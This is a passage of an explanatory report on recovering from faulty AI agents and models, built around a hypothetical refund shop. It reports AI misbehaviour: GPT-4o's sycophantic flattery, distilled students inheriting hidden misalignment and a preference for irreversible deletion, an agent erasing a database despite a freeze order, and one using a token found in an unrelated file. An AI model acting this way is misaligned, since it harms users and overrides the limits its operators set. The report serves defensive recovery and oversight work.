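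| Lower the weight of suspicious notes | A method that recognises the wrong notes | None deleted, but some may become hard to retrieve | The error may return if the weights change |

Here the 09:00 copy is probably the best choice, because the shop knows when the fault began and six hours of notes are a small loss. The shop could keep the contaminated memory offline and copy back useful notes, such as customers' stated preferences, after checking them against its own records. If the false rule had been there for three months, restoring an earlier copy would lose far more, and tracing the affected notes would be worth the work. Tracing them would require the same kind of dependency records that help the shop find wrong refunds.

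Wiping the memory makes sense when it holds little of value or the operator can't tell which copies are clean. It also suits an agent that can look up most of what it needs in a database better than one whose notes are the only record of what customers asked for.

Whichever option the shop chooses, it should first stop the agent from reading and writing memories, because the agent could otherwise add new copies of the error during the clean-up. The shop should also correct or exclude the old transcripts before the harness summarises them again.

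Before the agent goes back to work, staff can test it on several late-delivery orders in fresh conversations, with payments switched off, and compare the amounts with the written policy. Asking a second agent to check isn't enough if it reads the same memory. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, when an agent had followed a revoked rule, a reviewing agent with access to the same entries chose the same unsafe action in 96.3% of cases.

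Passing a test doesn't prove that the memory is clean. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word but left it out of the facts it returned to the agent. A differently worded request might have retrieved the text. The smaller model that the shop trained at noon is even harder to clean, because its errors are in its weights, which have no separate entries to delete.

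## What does withdrawing a faulty model leave behind in models trained on its outputs?

The refund shop can discard its smaller model if nobody has used it yet. Weights are ordinary data, so a company that has saved an earlier version can restore it unchanged. Withdrawal becomes harder when other models have already been trained on the faulty version's outputs.

### What OpenAI's rollback restored

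OpenAI returned to earlier weights in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

- *Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:* OpenAI released the update.
- *Sunday 27 April:* Staff saw that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced the harm quickly.
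- *Monday 28 April:* OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The problem took about three days to detect. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the update.

After OpenAI rolled back the GPT‑4o update, new replies came from the earlier weights, but the replies already sent remained. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The rollback also did not reverse any decisions users had made on the model's encouragement, such as quitting a job. ChatGPT can save notes about its users, and OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, so notes saved while the faulty model was in use may have needed a separate clean-up.

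The faulty version's outputs could also affect later models. One probable cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Ratings collected that weekend could make a later model more agreeable too, unless OpenAI excluded them. OpenAI also trains its models on ideal responses written by "humans or existing models". There is no evidence that it used the sycophantic version's replies in this way, but OpenAI doesn't mention any check for them in its account.

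Restoring older weights can also break things people built for the newer version. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a particular job, depends on its exact base model. A prompt may also depend on the model usually answering in a certain format. No standard software tracks these dependencies, so a company that rolls back a model has to find and test the matching adapters and prompts itself.

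### How a fault outlives its source

In its simplest form, distillation from one model, the teacher, to another, the student, has four steps:

1. Developers give the teacher many prompts and save its answers.
2. They filter out answers that are wrong or harmful.
3. They adjust the student's weights to make the remaining answers more likely.
4. They put the student into service without the teacher.

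The student has its own weights, so withdrawing the teacher after the third step does not change it. Companies distil models because a small student is cheaper to run, and a student may stay in use long after its teacher is withdrawn.

Bad examples are the obvious way for a fault to spread, and about 30 of the 300 refunds in the smaller model's training data were too high. The shop could remove those transcripts and retrain the model. Experiments since 2025 show that a student trained on the other 270 can still have the fault, though most developers would expect it not to.

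### A preference for owls, carried by numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, student models based on GPT-4.1 named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The rate was 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

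The effect also occurred with computer code and written mathematical reasoning. A student trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, also became misaligned, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither they nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find signs of the traits in the data.

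A theorem in the study helps explain how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. In a simplified version, the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the output for some input changes with the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this moves it towards the teacher, we take the inner product with Δ:

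Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore also bring the student closer to the teacher's preference for owls. The argument covers one small step and doesn't predict how strong a trait will become after thousands of steps.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers after training on the relevant teacher's data, compared with 0.06% in the control. But some animals became less popular after training that should have favoured them, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Nobody has yet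 explained why that model differs.

### A preference for deleting things

Agents choose actions as well as words, and Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous choice of action could spread in the same way. The main experiment went as follows:

1. They trained a teacher, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response.
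2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as recording test results.
3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "wipe" or "clean".
4. They trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans.
5. They gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had unusual login activity. The student could delete the account, but it could also suspend it or ask for a review.

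The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a second test, tools changed a simulated system and the agent could look up information before acting. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these runs, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

Some of the increase did not come from the teacher's preference. Dang and colleagues also trained students on plans from two other teachers. One had learned random harmless tasks, and the other the same 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of deletions.

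| Model | Destructive first choice in a single plan | Destructive first choice when it could investigate | Runs ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Training on short plans seems to make any student commit to an action quickly, and in a single plan that action is sometimes destructive. Once the agents could investigate, the two control students made first choices much like the original model's. The deleting teacher's student remained 20 percentage points above the reversible-action teacher's student, and that gap is the best estimate of how much the teacher's preference added.

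Students varied widely around the average. Three students trained in the same way, each on plans from its own deleting teacher, chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of single plans. A company therefore can't test one student and assume the next will behave similarly.

Better filtering didn't help. A second language model checked 1,200 plans that had passed the filter and removed only one, and the new students chose destruction in 41.8% of trials. The filter might even help transmit the preference through what it removes. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teachers' plans but almost none of the other teachers'. For example, if a teacher wanted to delete every old log file, the filter would remove all its plans for old logs, and the student would see no example of handling one carefully. This can't be the whole explanation, because the preference also spread between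 larger models whose data the filter left mostly intact.

When a task clearly forbade destruction, the student acted destructively in at most 3% of trials in nearly every condition, though the rate reached 14.1% in one. The student also scored about as well as the original model on general knowledge and mathematics, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the problem.

The models were small, and each plan was only about a dozen words long. A realistic command-line test for a similar effect found two cases in 26 tasks, too few to distinguish from chance. The experiment shows that the risk exists, but not how often companies' distillation runs produce such a student.

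### When the teacher writes nothing

Many developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. If the student gives a piece of text *x*ᵢ the probability π_S(*x*ᵢ) and the teacher gives it π_T(*x*ᵢ), each given the text before it, training reduces the average of

Σ [log π_S(*x*ᵢ) − log π_T(*x*ᵢ)].

The student learns to avoid text to which the teacher assigns low probability. It never trains on a sentence the teacher wrote, which might seem to prevent hidden transmission from the teacher.

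Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that a teacher model can pass on misalignment even when its text is filtered before students train on it. With Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned teachers gave harmful but coherent answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students reached 57.6% when they trained on filtered text from the teacher and 67.2% when the teacher only scored answers the students had written. In a similar test, the researchers removed the student's harmful answers before each training step, and the student became just as misaligned.

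The prompts affected how much misbehaviour spread to the students. When the prompts were mathematics problems instead of general questions, on-policy distillation raised the rate only to 24.5%. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which kinds of misbehaviour the student inherits, and the data determine how much.

Keeping the training text isn't enough for recovery, because the text from an on-policy run would contain only the student's own harmless-looking answers. To find the affected students after withdrawing a teacher, a company must also have recorded which model scored those answers.

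### Does a different base model protect the student?

A company can reduce the hidden transfer of traits by using a student from a different model family than the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected GPT-4.1 nano students but not Qwen2.5 students. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

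*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this more strictly by using each student model to select the 10,000 number lists, out of 40,000, that should have affected it most. When the teacher was a misaligned Qwen model, a Llama student still gave harmful answers in only 0.43% of cases and a Gemma student in 0.21%, compared with 45.20% for a Qwen student.

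Traits may pass between model families more easily through agents' plans than through numbers. In the deletion experiment, Qwen students of a Llama teacher chose destruction in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model. This evidence is weak because one of the three students chose destruction much less often than the original, and there was no Qwen student of a harmless teacher for comparison.

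The preference for deletion also spread from Llama's 8-billion-parameter model to its 3-billion-parameter model, where it raised the destructive rate from 3.6% to 16.6%. The two models are partly related, because Meta made the smaller one in part by cutting down the larger one.

Using a different base model doesn't protect a student model from learning errors that are visible in its training transcripts. For example, any capable student can learn to pay $65 from transcripts in which the agent paid $65.

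### Finding a trait nobody has named

A company that withdraws a teacher model may not know all its faults, so it can't test the student models for each one. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes STIFLE, a method that starts the search for inherited traits from the changes that training made to the student's weights.

The method uses several datasets from the same teacher, for example number lists, code and news summaries. Developers fine-tune the same base model separately on each one and record the change in its weights, Δⱼ. A trait that the teacher adds to everything should appear to a similar extent in every change, while the skills needed for code or summaries should vary. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* measures how the changes vary around it, the estimated direction of the trait is

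û = *S*⁻¹Δ̄ / |*S*⁻¹Δ̄|.

Suppose four datasets move the weights by 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 6, 2, 6 and 2 along the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 4. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the rescaled change mostly reflects the trait.

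Developers can then exaggerate this direction to see what it represents. When Egan and colleagues did so, the model mentioned its favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the right amount of the direction suppressed the preference without harming the model's performance on the tasks they measured.

The tests covered only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model. The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher had no hidden trait, so a person has to judge whether that direction matters. The method would also miss a trait that appears only in certain situations.

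STIFLE needs several datasets from the faulty teacher, so a company that deletes the teacher and all its outputs on the day of withdrawal may be unable to diagnose the students. It would do better to take the teacher out of service and keep a copy offline for investigators.

Liu and colleagues propose a different control to use during training. Their software repeatedly measures how far the student has moved in the direction of a specified trait and penalises movement beyond a set range. In one test with Qwen, this reduced harmful answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. Developers must know the trait beforehand, and they must retrain the student to apply the method to an existing fault.

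### Which models descend from the faulty one?

None of these tests helps with a student that the company doesn't know about. Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and publish the result. Developers also merge models by combining their weights. All of these are derived models, and a model's lineage is the record of its origins.

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). The site's field for naming a base model is optional, and nobody verifies the entries. *modelDNA* cites an earlier survey that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. If that share still holds, over 1.7 million repositories have no documented parent, although some of them contain models trained from scratch, which have no parent.

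A derived model's weights hold some evidence of its parent, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. The modelDNA software reads 100 to 300 megabytes from a model of about 15 gigabytes, always sampling the same positions, and compares the sample with those of 37 known base models. In a test with 13 derived models, it identified the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. The test was small, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can alter the weights to make matching harder.

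Fingerprints can also reveal the recipe of a merged model. If the merge is roughly a weighted average, its sample *y* is the same average of the parents' samples:

*y* ≈ Σ αᵢ*x*ᵢ, where Σ αᵢ = 1.

The software estimated weights of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for a model whose author had published them as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It needs a list of possible parent models to make these estimates.

Fingerprints can't detect distillation, as Bin Adil and Aamir state. A student trained on a faulty teacher's answers has weights that resemble those of its own base model, so its fingerprint doesn't identify the teacher. A scan can therefore find fine-tuned copies of a withdrawn model but not its students.

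The probabilities a model assigns to particular texts may also help identify the model it was derived from. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, measured these probabilities for examples from known training sets. Fine-tuning raises them, and models derived later inherit the increase, so the pattern shows which model came first. On 25 small family trees, the method found the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among seven models.

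A company could perhaps use its faulty agent's transcripts in the same way to check whether a suspect model had trained on them, but Ogawa and colleagues didn't test this. Their method also assumes that the investigator knows all the training tasks and has every model in the family, which would rarely be true on a public site.

### LAION-5B, traced forward

The withdrawal of the image dataset LAION-5B shows how quickly it can become hard to trace which models were trained on withdrawn material. The German non-profit LAION published the dataset in 2022 as a list of links to more than five billion captioned web images. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it, and LAION took it offline.

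| Where the data had gone | What happened after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| LAION's own copy | LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024, without 2,236 suspect links |
| Copies that others had downloaded | Owners could compare theirs with the cleaned version and delete the difference |
| Models trained on the data | Their weights stayed the same; the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people's copies remained |
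| Models derived from those models | Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list them all |
| Generated images that others used as training data | No general record exists |

LAION could clean its list entry by entry, which isn't possible with a model's weights. It is also uncertain which models were trained on the illegal images, because developers used different selections and some links no longer worked. To find out for one model, an investigator would need the exact list of images its developers had downloaded.

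The cleaned version came out eight months after the original went offline. During that time, a responsible developer who held a copy knew that some entries were illegal but had no complete list of them.

### Retrain, unlearn, suppress or recall?

Retraining from clean data is the most dependable remedy, because the new model is never exposed to the fault. The time and money required depend on where the fault entered. Each of the deletion experiments took at most six hours on a single graphics processor, so a company can easily replace a small student of that kind. Retraining a large base model can take months and cost many millions of dollars. If the fault can spread invisibly, the clean data has to come from a sound teacher, since filtering a faulty teacher's answers may not remove the trait.

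*Unlearning* changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. It takes far less computation than retraining a large model, but the effect may not last. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had supposedly unlearned copyrighted or private text. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve general ability, the models still retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. After quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding mostly reversed it.

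More durable unlearning takes more computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first made a model unlearn something, then added random noise to a copy's weights and trained the copy on the first model's outputs. The result resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing. Distillation can therefore filter out a fault as well as pass it on. The noise probably helps because it destroys some of the shared starting weights that hidden traits seem to need.

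Evidence from 2026 also suggests that targeted repairs may not last. Liu and colleagues describe BLOCK-EM, which during training blocks selected internal features linked to misalignment. It worked in short training runs, but the misbehaviour later returned, apparently through other parts of the network. Unlearning also usually starts from examples of what the model should forget, but the student in the deletion experiment had no examples of deletion in its training data.

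*Suppression* leaves the fault in the model but stops it from affecting behaviour. Examples include OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt and removing the direction found by STIFLE. An instruction takes minutes to write, and the deletion student mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. But the company has to know what to prohibit, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the instruction out.

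Retraining a faulty model with a sound teacher may work better. Askin and colleagues did this with models they had misaligned, and the rate of harmful answers fell nearly to its level before the misalignment, even though the new training data wasn't specifically related to safety. They had created the fault by training the models directly on harmful answers, so an inherited fault may not disappear as easily. They also didn't test whether the fault returned after further training.

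*Recall* means asking everyone who has the model to stop using it. If users reach the model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. Users then have to adapt their prompts and other parts of their systems to a replacement. With open weights, recall depends on people hearing about the fault and choosing to stop using the model. The question of who must notify them belongs in the recovery plan.

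| Remedy | What the company needs | Main cost | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Data from a sound source | Hours for a small student, months for a large base model | Yes, if the data are sound |
| Unlearning | Examples of what to remove | Moderate, or most of a full retraining for a durable result | Often not |
| Suppression by instruction | Knowledge of the fault | Very low | Only while the instruction is in place |
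| Training with a sound teacher | A sound model, ideally from the same family | Another training run | Untested for inherited faults |
| Recall | A list of everyone who has the model | Lost service and work for every user | Only where people comply |

### Orders to delete models

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as the data used to train them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos.

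A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same.

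These cases show that a company may have to give up a model as well as the data used to build it. Rite Aid's is the closest of the three to a faulty agent, because the system's mistakes were part of the complaint and the order extended to other companies. But the cases are weak precedents for distillation. The companies settled, so no court decided whether such an order could cover a model that someone else had trained on a deleted model's outputs. The FTC also has to show unfair or deceptive conduct, or a breach of a specific rule, and an unintended fault in a lawfully trained model may involve neither.

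### What the shop should do with its smaller model

The refund agent's error came from a wrong note, not from its weights. That doesn't rule out a hidden effect on the smaller model, because the owl-loving teacher's preference also came from a prompt. Nobody has tested whether a mistaken rule about late deliveries can spread in the same way through correct refunds. Such spread is less likely if the two models were built from different base models.

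The shop can easily retrain the model, so it doesn't need to settle the question. It can discard the noon version and train a new one on transcripts from before 09:00, or on new transcripts from the repaired agent. It should then give the new model the same late-delivery test it gave the repaired agent. If a sister company had downloaded the noon version at one o'clock, the shop would also need a record of that download. A fingerprint could identify a renamed copy of the noon version, but not a new model that the sister company had trained on the noon version's answers.

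## How do organisations stop a faulty agent and carry on without it?

The shop can wait until tomorrow to clean a memory or retrain a model, but it has to stop the refund agent at 15:00 because the agent overpays another customer about every six minutes. The shop then has to decide who will handle the next hour's 100 refunds.

A faulty agent keeps running, so somebody has to decide to switch off a service that seems to work, whereas after a server failure the service has already stopped and the recovery team has to restart it.

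### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had to make that decision long before companies used AI agents. Its order router, the program that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, followed fixed rules and involved no language model. But like an agent, it made trades that nobody could simply reverse, and it made them faster than staff could work out what was wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

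1. Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme that began on 1 August. A technician copied the new code to seven of its eight servers and missed one. Nobody checked the work.
2. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades, without retesting the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on.
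3. From 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. After the opening, 212 customer orders activated the old function on the eighth server. Without a working count, it kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.
5. Staff searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too.

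In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The loss was $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

Removing the new code was a rollback, often a sensible response to a bad update. It made things worse because Knight restored the old code while incoming orders still carried the setting meant for the new version. Rolling back an agent can fail in the same way. If the shop restored last month's instructions, which express refunds in cents, after the payment system had switched to dollars, a $25 refund would become $2,500.

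Senior staff at Knight Capital saw unwanted shares piling up in one account soon after the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

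### Detecting the fault and halting new actions

A dead server is easy to detect because it stops responding. The faulty refund agent still responds to every customer, so the shop has to check its results. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. In the shop, a similar program could compare each refund with the price of the order, and it would have caught the first overpayment.

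An alarm on the total amount refunded is cruder but easier to build. If correct refunds average $25, the agent normally pays out $2,500 an hour, and the fault raises this to $2,900. An alarm set at 10% above normal would go off within about an hour, as long as ordinary variation is less than 10%.

The person who receives the alarm needs permission to stop the agent without first finding the cause or asking a manager. How long they should check before stopping it depends on how much damage the stop and the fault would each do. An unnecessary one-hour stop delays 100 refunds, while an hour of the fault costs the shop $400, so a few minutes of checking is reasonable here, though it would not have been at the rate Knight was losing money.

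The stop also has to work whatever the model does. Telling the Replit agent to freeze the code didn't prevent it from erasing a database. The shop should block refunds in the payment system or the harness, where the model's output can't override the block. For this fault, stopping the agent completely is safer than leaving it able to look up orders and answer questions, because with the wrong note still in its context, it might promise a customer $65.

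The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for how banks, insurers and similar financial firms protect and recover their computer systems. It requires network connections that can be "instantaneously severed or segmented" to prevent a problem from spreading. It also requires alert thresholds that trigger a response, which Knight's unread emails did not have.

### Actions already in flight

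When a database restarts after a crash, it cancels unfinished transactions by itself. Stopping an agent cancels nothing at the bank. Staff have to sort its open requests by how far each one got:

- They can delete a refund that is still waiting in the shop's own queue.
- For a refund that the agent sent without receiving a confirmation, they have to ask the payment company what happened. Sending it again could pay the customer twice.
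- They may still be able to cancel a refund that the payment company has accepted but not settled.

Speed matters most for refunds awaiting settlement. Suppose the shop can cancel a refund within two hours of issuing it. At 15:00, about 200 refunds can still be cancelled, including roughly 20 overpayments worth $800. With every six minutes of delay, one more overpayment becomes too old to cancel.

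Staff should also check the payment company's list again later, because a delayed request can take effect after the agent that sent it has stopped. If the agent had passed work to other agents, staff need to stop those separately.

### Credentials, scheduled jobs and logs

After an agent's fault, staff have to cancel its passwords, whereas technicians restoring a server normally leave them in place because the server needs them. Ding and colleagues list credentials, open commitments and triggers (stored conditions that start the agent) among the things that outlast an agent's session. Stopping the program removes none of them. In the shop's case, the next day's noon job would still train another model on the afternoon's bad transcripts.

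Organisations should revoke every credential the agent could read, since the PocketOS agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The recovery team needs its own login first. Otherwise the shop could lock itself out of the payment system while it still has time to cancel refunds.

Before anyone repairs or restarts the agent, staff should copy its context, memory, instructions, tool calls and replies, and record which model version it used, because the context may disappear when the agent's harness shuts down. They should store the copy where the agent can't write to it and limit who can read it, since it will contain customers' messages. Copying should never delay the halt. The shop can block payments first and leave the harness running until the copy is complete.

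DORA requires firms to keep readily accessible records of activities before and during a disruption. If a firm restarts a faulty agent without first saving the agent's context, it may be unable to explain any of the agent's payments, even if it recorded them all.

### Who handles the refunds in the meantime?

The shop can choose from four kinds of fallback.

| Fallback | When it helps | What goes wrong with the refund agent |
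|---|---|---|
| An older version of the model | The fault came with a model update | It reads the same wrong note |
| Another supplier's model | The first supplier's model is faulty or unavailable | It reads the same note, and the instructions may suit it less well |
| Fixed rules | The cases are routine | Unusual requests have to wait |
| People | Cases need judgment, or nobody knows the cause yet | There may be too few clerks, or they may be out of practice |

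A second supplier protects the shop well against an outage at the first, but less well against wrong decisions, because models from different companies can share inputs and weaknesses. The frontier models Li tested were almost equally prone to duplicates when the network delivered a request twice. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a reviewing agent given the same revoked rules usually made the same unsafe choice. Before switching models, the shop should remove any notes and instructions it suspects, or the new model may start overpaying too.

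Fixed rules can also fail, but they fail the same way every time, so staff can find all the affected cases with one query. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, who recommends scripts for critical tasks even when an agent plans the work. The shop's script might refund any returned item under $100 and send everything else to a clerk. A script can also write an "undo file" that describes the original state or the exact reverse operation.

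Combining rules with people reduces the number of clerks needed. If a clerk takes four minutes per refund, 100 refunds an hour require 400 minutes of work, or seven clerks. If the script settles 70 of them, two clerks can handle the other 30. The shop may not need full capacity, because most customers can wait until the next day for a refund if the shop tells them about the delay. A hospital or an emergency service often can't delay its work.

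Two available clerks are little help if neither has handled a refund since the shop began using the agent a year ago. Their logins may have expired, and the written procedure may describe a payment screen that no longer exists. According to Withers' *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Singapore's government asks in its guidance for training so that users of agents keep their foundational skills. The shop could also have clerks always handle five refunds an hour, which would keep them in practice and let the shop compare their decisions with the agent's.

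### Should another agent repair the damage?

An agent could quickly do much of the tedious work of checking 600 refunds against their orders, emails and bank records. But if it can change those records, it can also damage them, as the customer's report about Railway's repair agent suggests. It may also read the contaminated memory that caused the first fault.

A safer arrangement lets the agent read data and propose changes, but has something else make them. IT Brew describes one at a cleaning company, where an agent that updated job records risked overwriting good ones. CJ Combs, a consultant, added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary store and checks for duplicates and other signs of overwriting. An employee is then notified and can undo the mistake. The article doesn't say how many errors this catches.

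For the shop, an agent with read-only access could draft the list of 60 overpayments. A program could then check each amount against the order's price, and a clerk could approve the letters to customers. If the drafting agent missed an overpayment, the program's own search of all 600 refunds would find it.

### Reconciling with outside parties

Restoring a server mostly involves comparing the organisation's data with its own backups, but after an agent's fault, another organisation often has better evidence of what happened. The shop's database lists 600 refunds, but suppose the payment company's statement lists 602. Two late requests may have gone through after the agent gave up on them, and no internal check would reveal this.

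Reconciliation is easier if the agent's actions are separate from everyone else's. Knight's unwanted shares collected in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares had come from. A company can avoid this by giving each agent its own payment account and its own login at every outside service.

DORA requires financial firms to run checks and reconciliations during recovery, including when they rebuild data from outside parties' records. If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, the firm must tell them about the incident and the firm's countermeasures without undue delay. The law sets no such deadline for the invented shop, but early notice still helps, because a customer who hears about the extra $40 today is less likely to have spent it.

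### Restarting in stages

Unlike a repaired server, an agent can pass a single test by luck. If its error rate is still *e*, the chance of *n* correct refunds in a row is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ,

assuming that the errors are independent. With an error rate of 10%, the agent would pass a test of 20 refunds 12% of the time, but a test of 50 only 0.5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with similar confidence to a standard 95% test takes about 300 correct refunds. Since this fault concerned late deliveries, the shop learns more from 50 late orders than from 300 ordinary ones.

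The shop could restart the agent as follows:

1. The agent processes the day's 600 requests in a copy of the system with payments switched off, and a program compares the amounts with the orders.
2. It handles ten live refunds an hour, and a clerk approves each one.
3. It works without approvals, but the payment system refuses any refund above the order's price.
4. It takes over all new requests, and then the backlog.

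While the clerks and the agent are both working, the shop has to assign each request to only one of them, or a customer may be paid twice. The backlog comes last because staff would be tempted to clear it by running the agent at full speed when they know least about whether the repair worked. Knight had also introduced its new code in stages over several days, but nobody checked whether each stage was complete.

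### Backups the agent can't reach

PocketOS lost its backups along with its live data. A company can avoid this by keeping copies in a separate account with its own administrators and having the backup system fetch data from the live system. The live system then needs no password for the backups, so an agent that finds every password on the live system still can't reach the backups.

Write-once storage adds another barrier by preventing anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting a copy until a set period has passed. The period should be longer than the company is likely to take to detect a problem. The encryption key needs the same protection, because a backup is useless if an agent has deleted the only key. A simple test is to log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a dummy backup.

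When firms restore data using their own systems, DORA requires those systems to be physically and logically segregated from the source. The scope of this requirement is uncertain. When a firm asked whether "source" means the live system or the place where the backup is stored, EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, replied in *DORA038* that the regulation doesn't define the term.

The isolated copies should include the agent's memory, instructions, tool settings and any adapters, as well as the company's databases. Commercial products cover some of this. IT Brew reports that the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" function in August 2025 that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. Rubrik's head of AI, Devvret Rishi, cautioned that bank transfers and other actions outside the company are harder to undo.

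### Recovery drills

A drill can show whether the clerks' logins work and whether anyone knows how to stop the agent. DORA requires firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year and after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions. The more detailed technical standard, reproduced by Springlex (2024), calls for severe but plausible scenarios, tests of outside suppliers' services where applicable, and switches to backup systems. The tests must also challenge the plan's assumptions. DORA also instructed the standard's drafters that tests should consider a service whose quality falls to an unacceptable level, as well as one that fails outright, which is particularly useful for agents.

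For a drill, the shop could plant a false refund rule in a copy of the agent and let that copy pay only test accounts. Staff who don't know the rule would have to notice the errors, stop the copy and find every affected refund. If the fault produced 60 overpayments and staff found 54, their search would have missed 10%. A drill that only switches the agent off and on again wouldn't test whether staff can notice the errors or find the affected refunds.

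No company appears to have published how long its staff took to stop a faulty agent in a drill, or what share of the damage they found. The law does little to make such results public, because DORA requires central securities depositories, which record who owns securities, to give their test results to regulators but not to the public.

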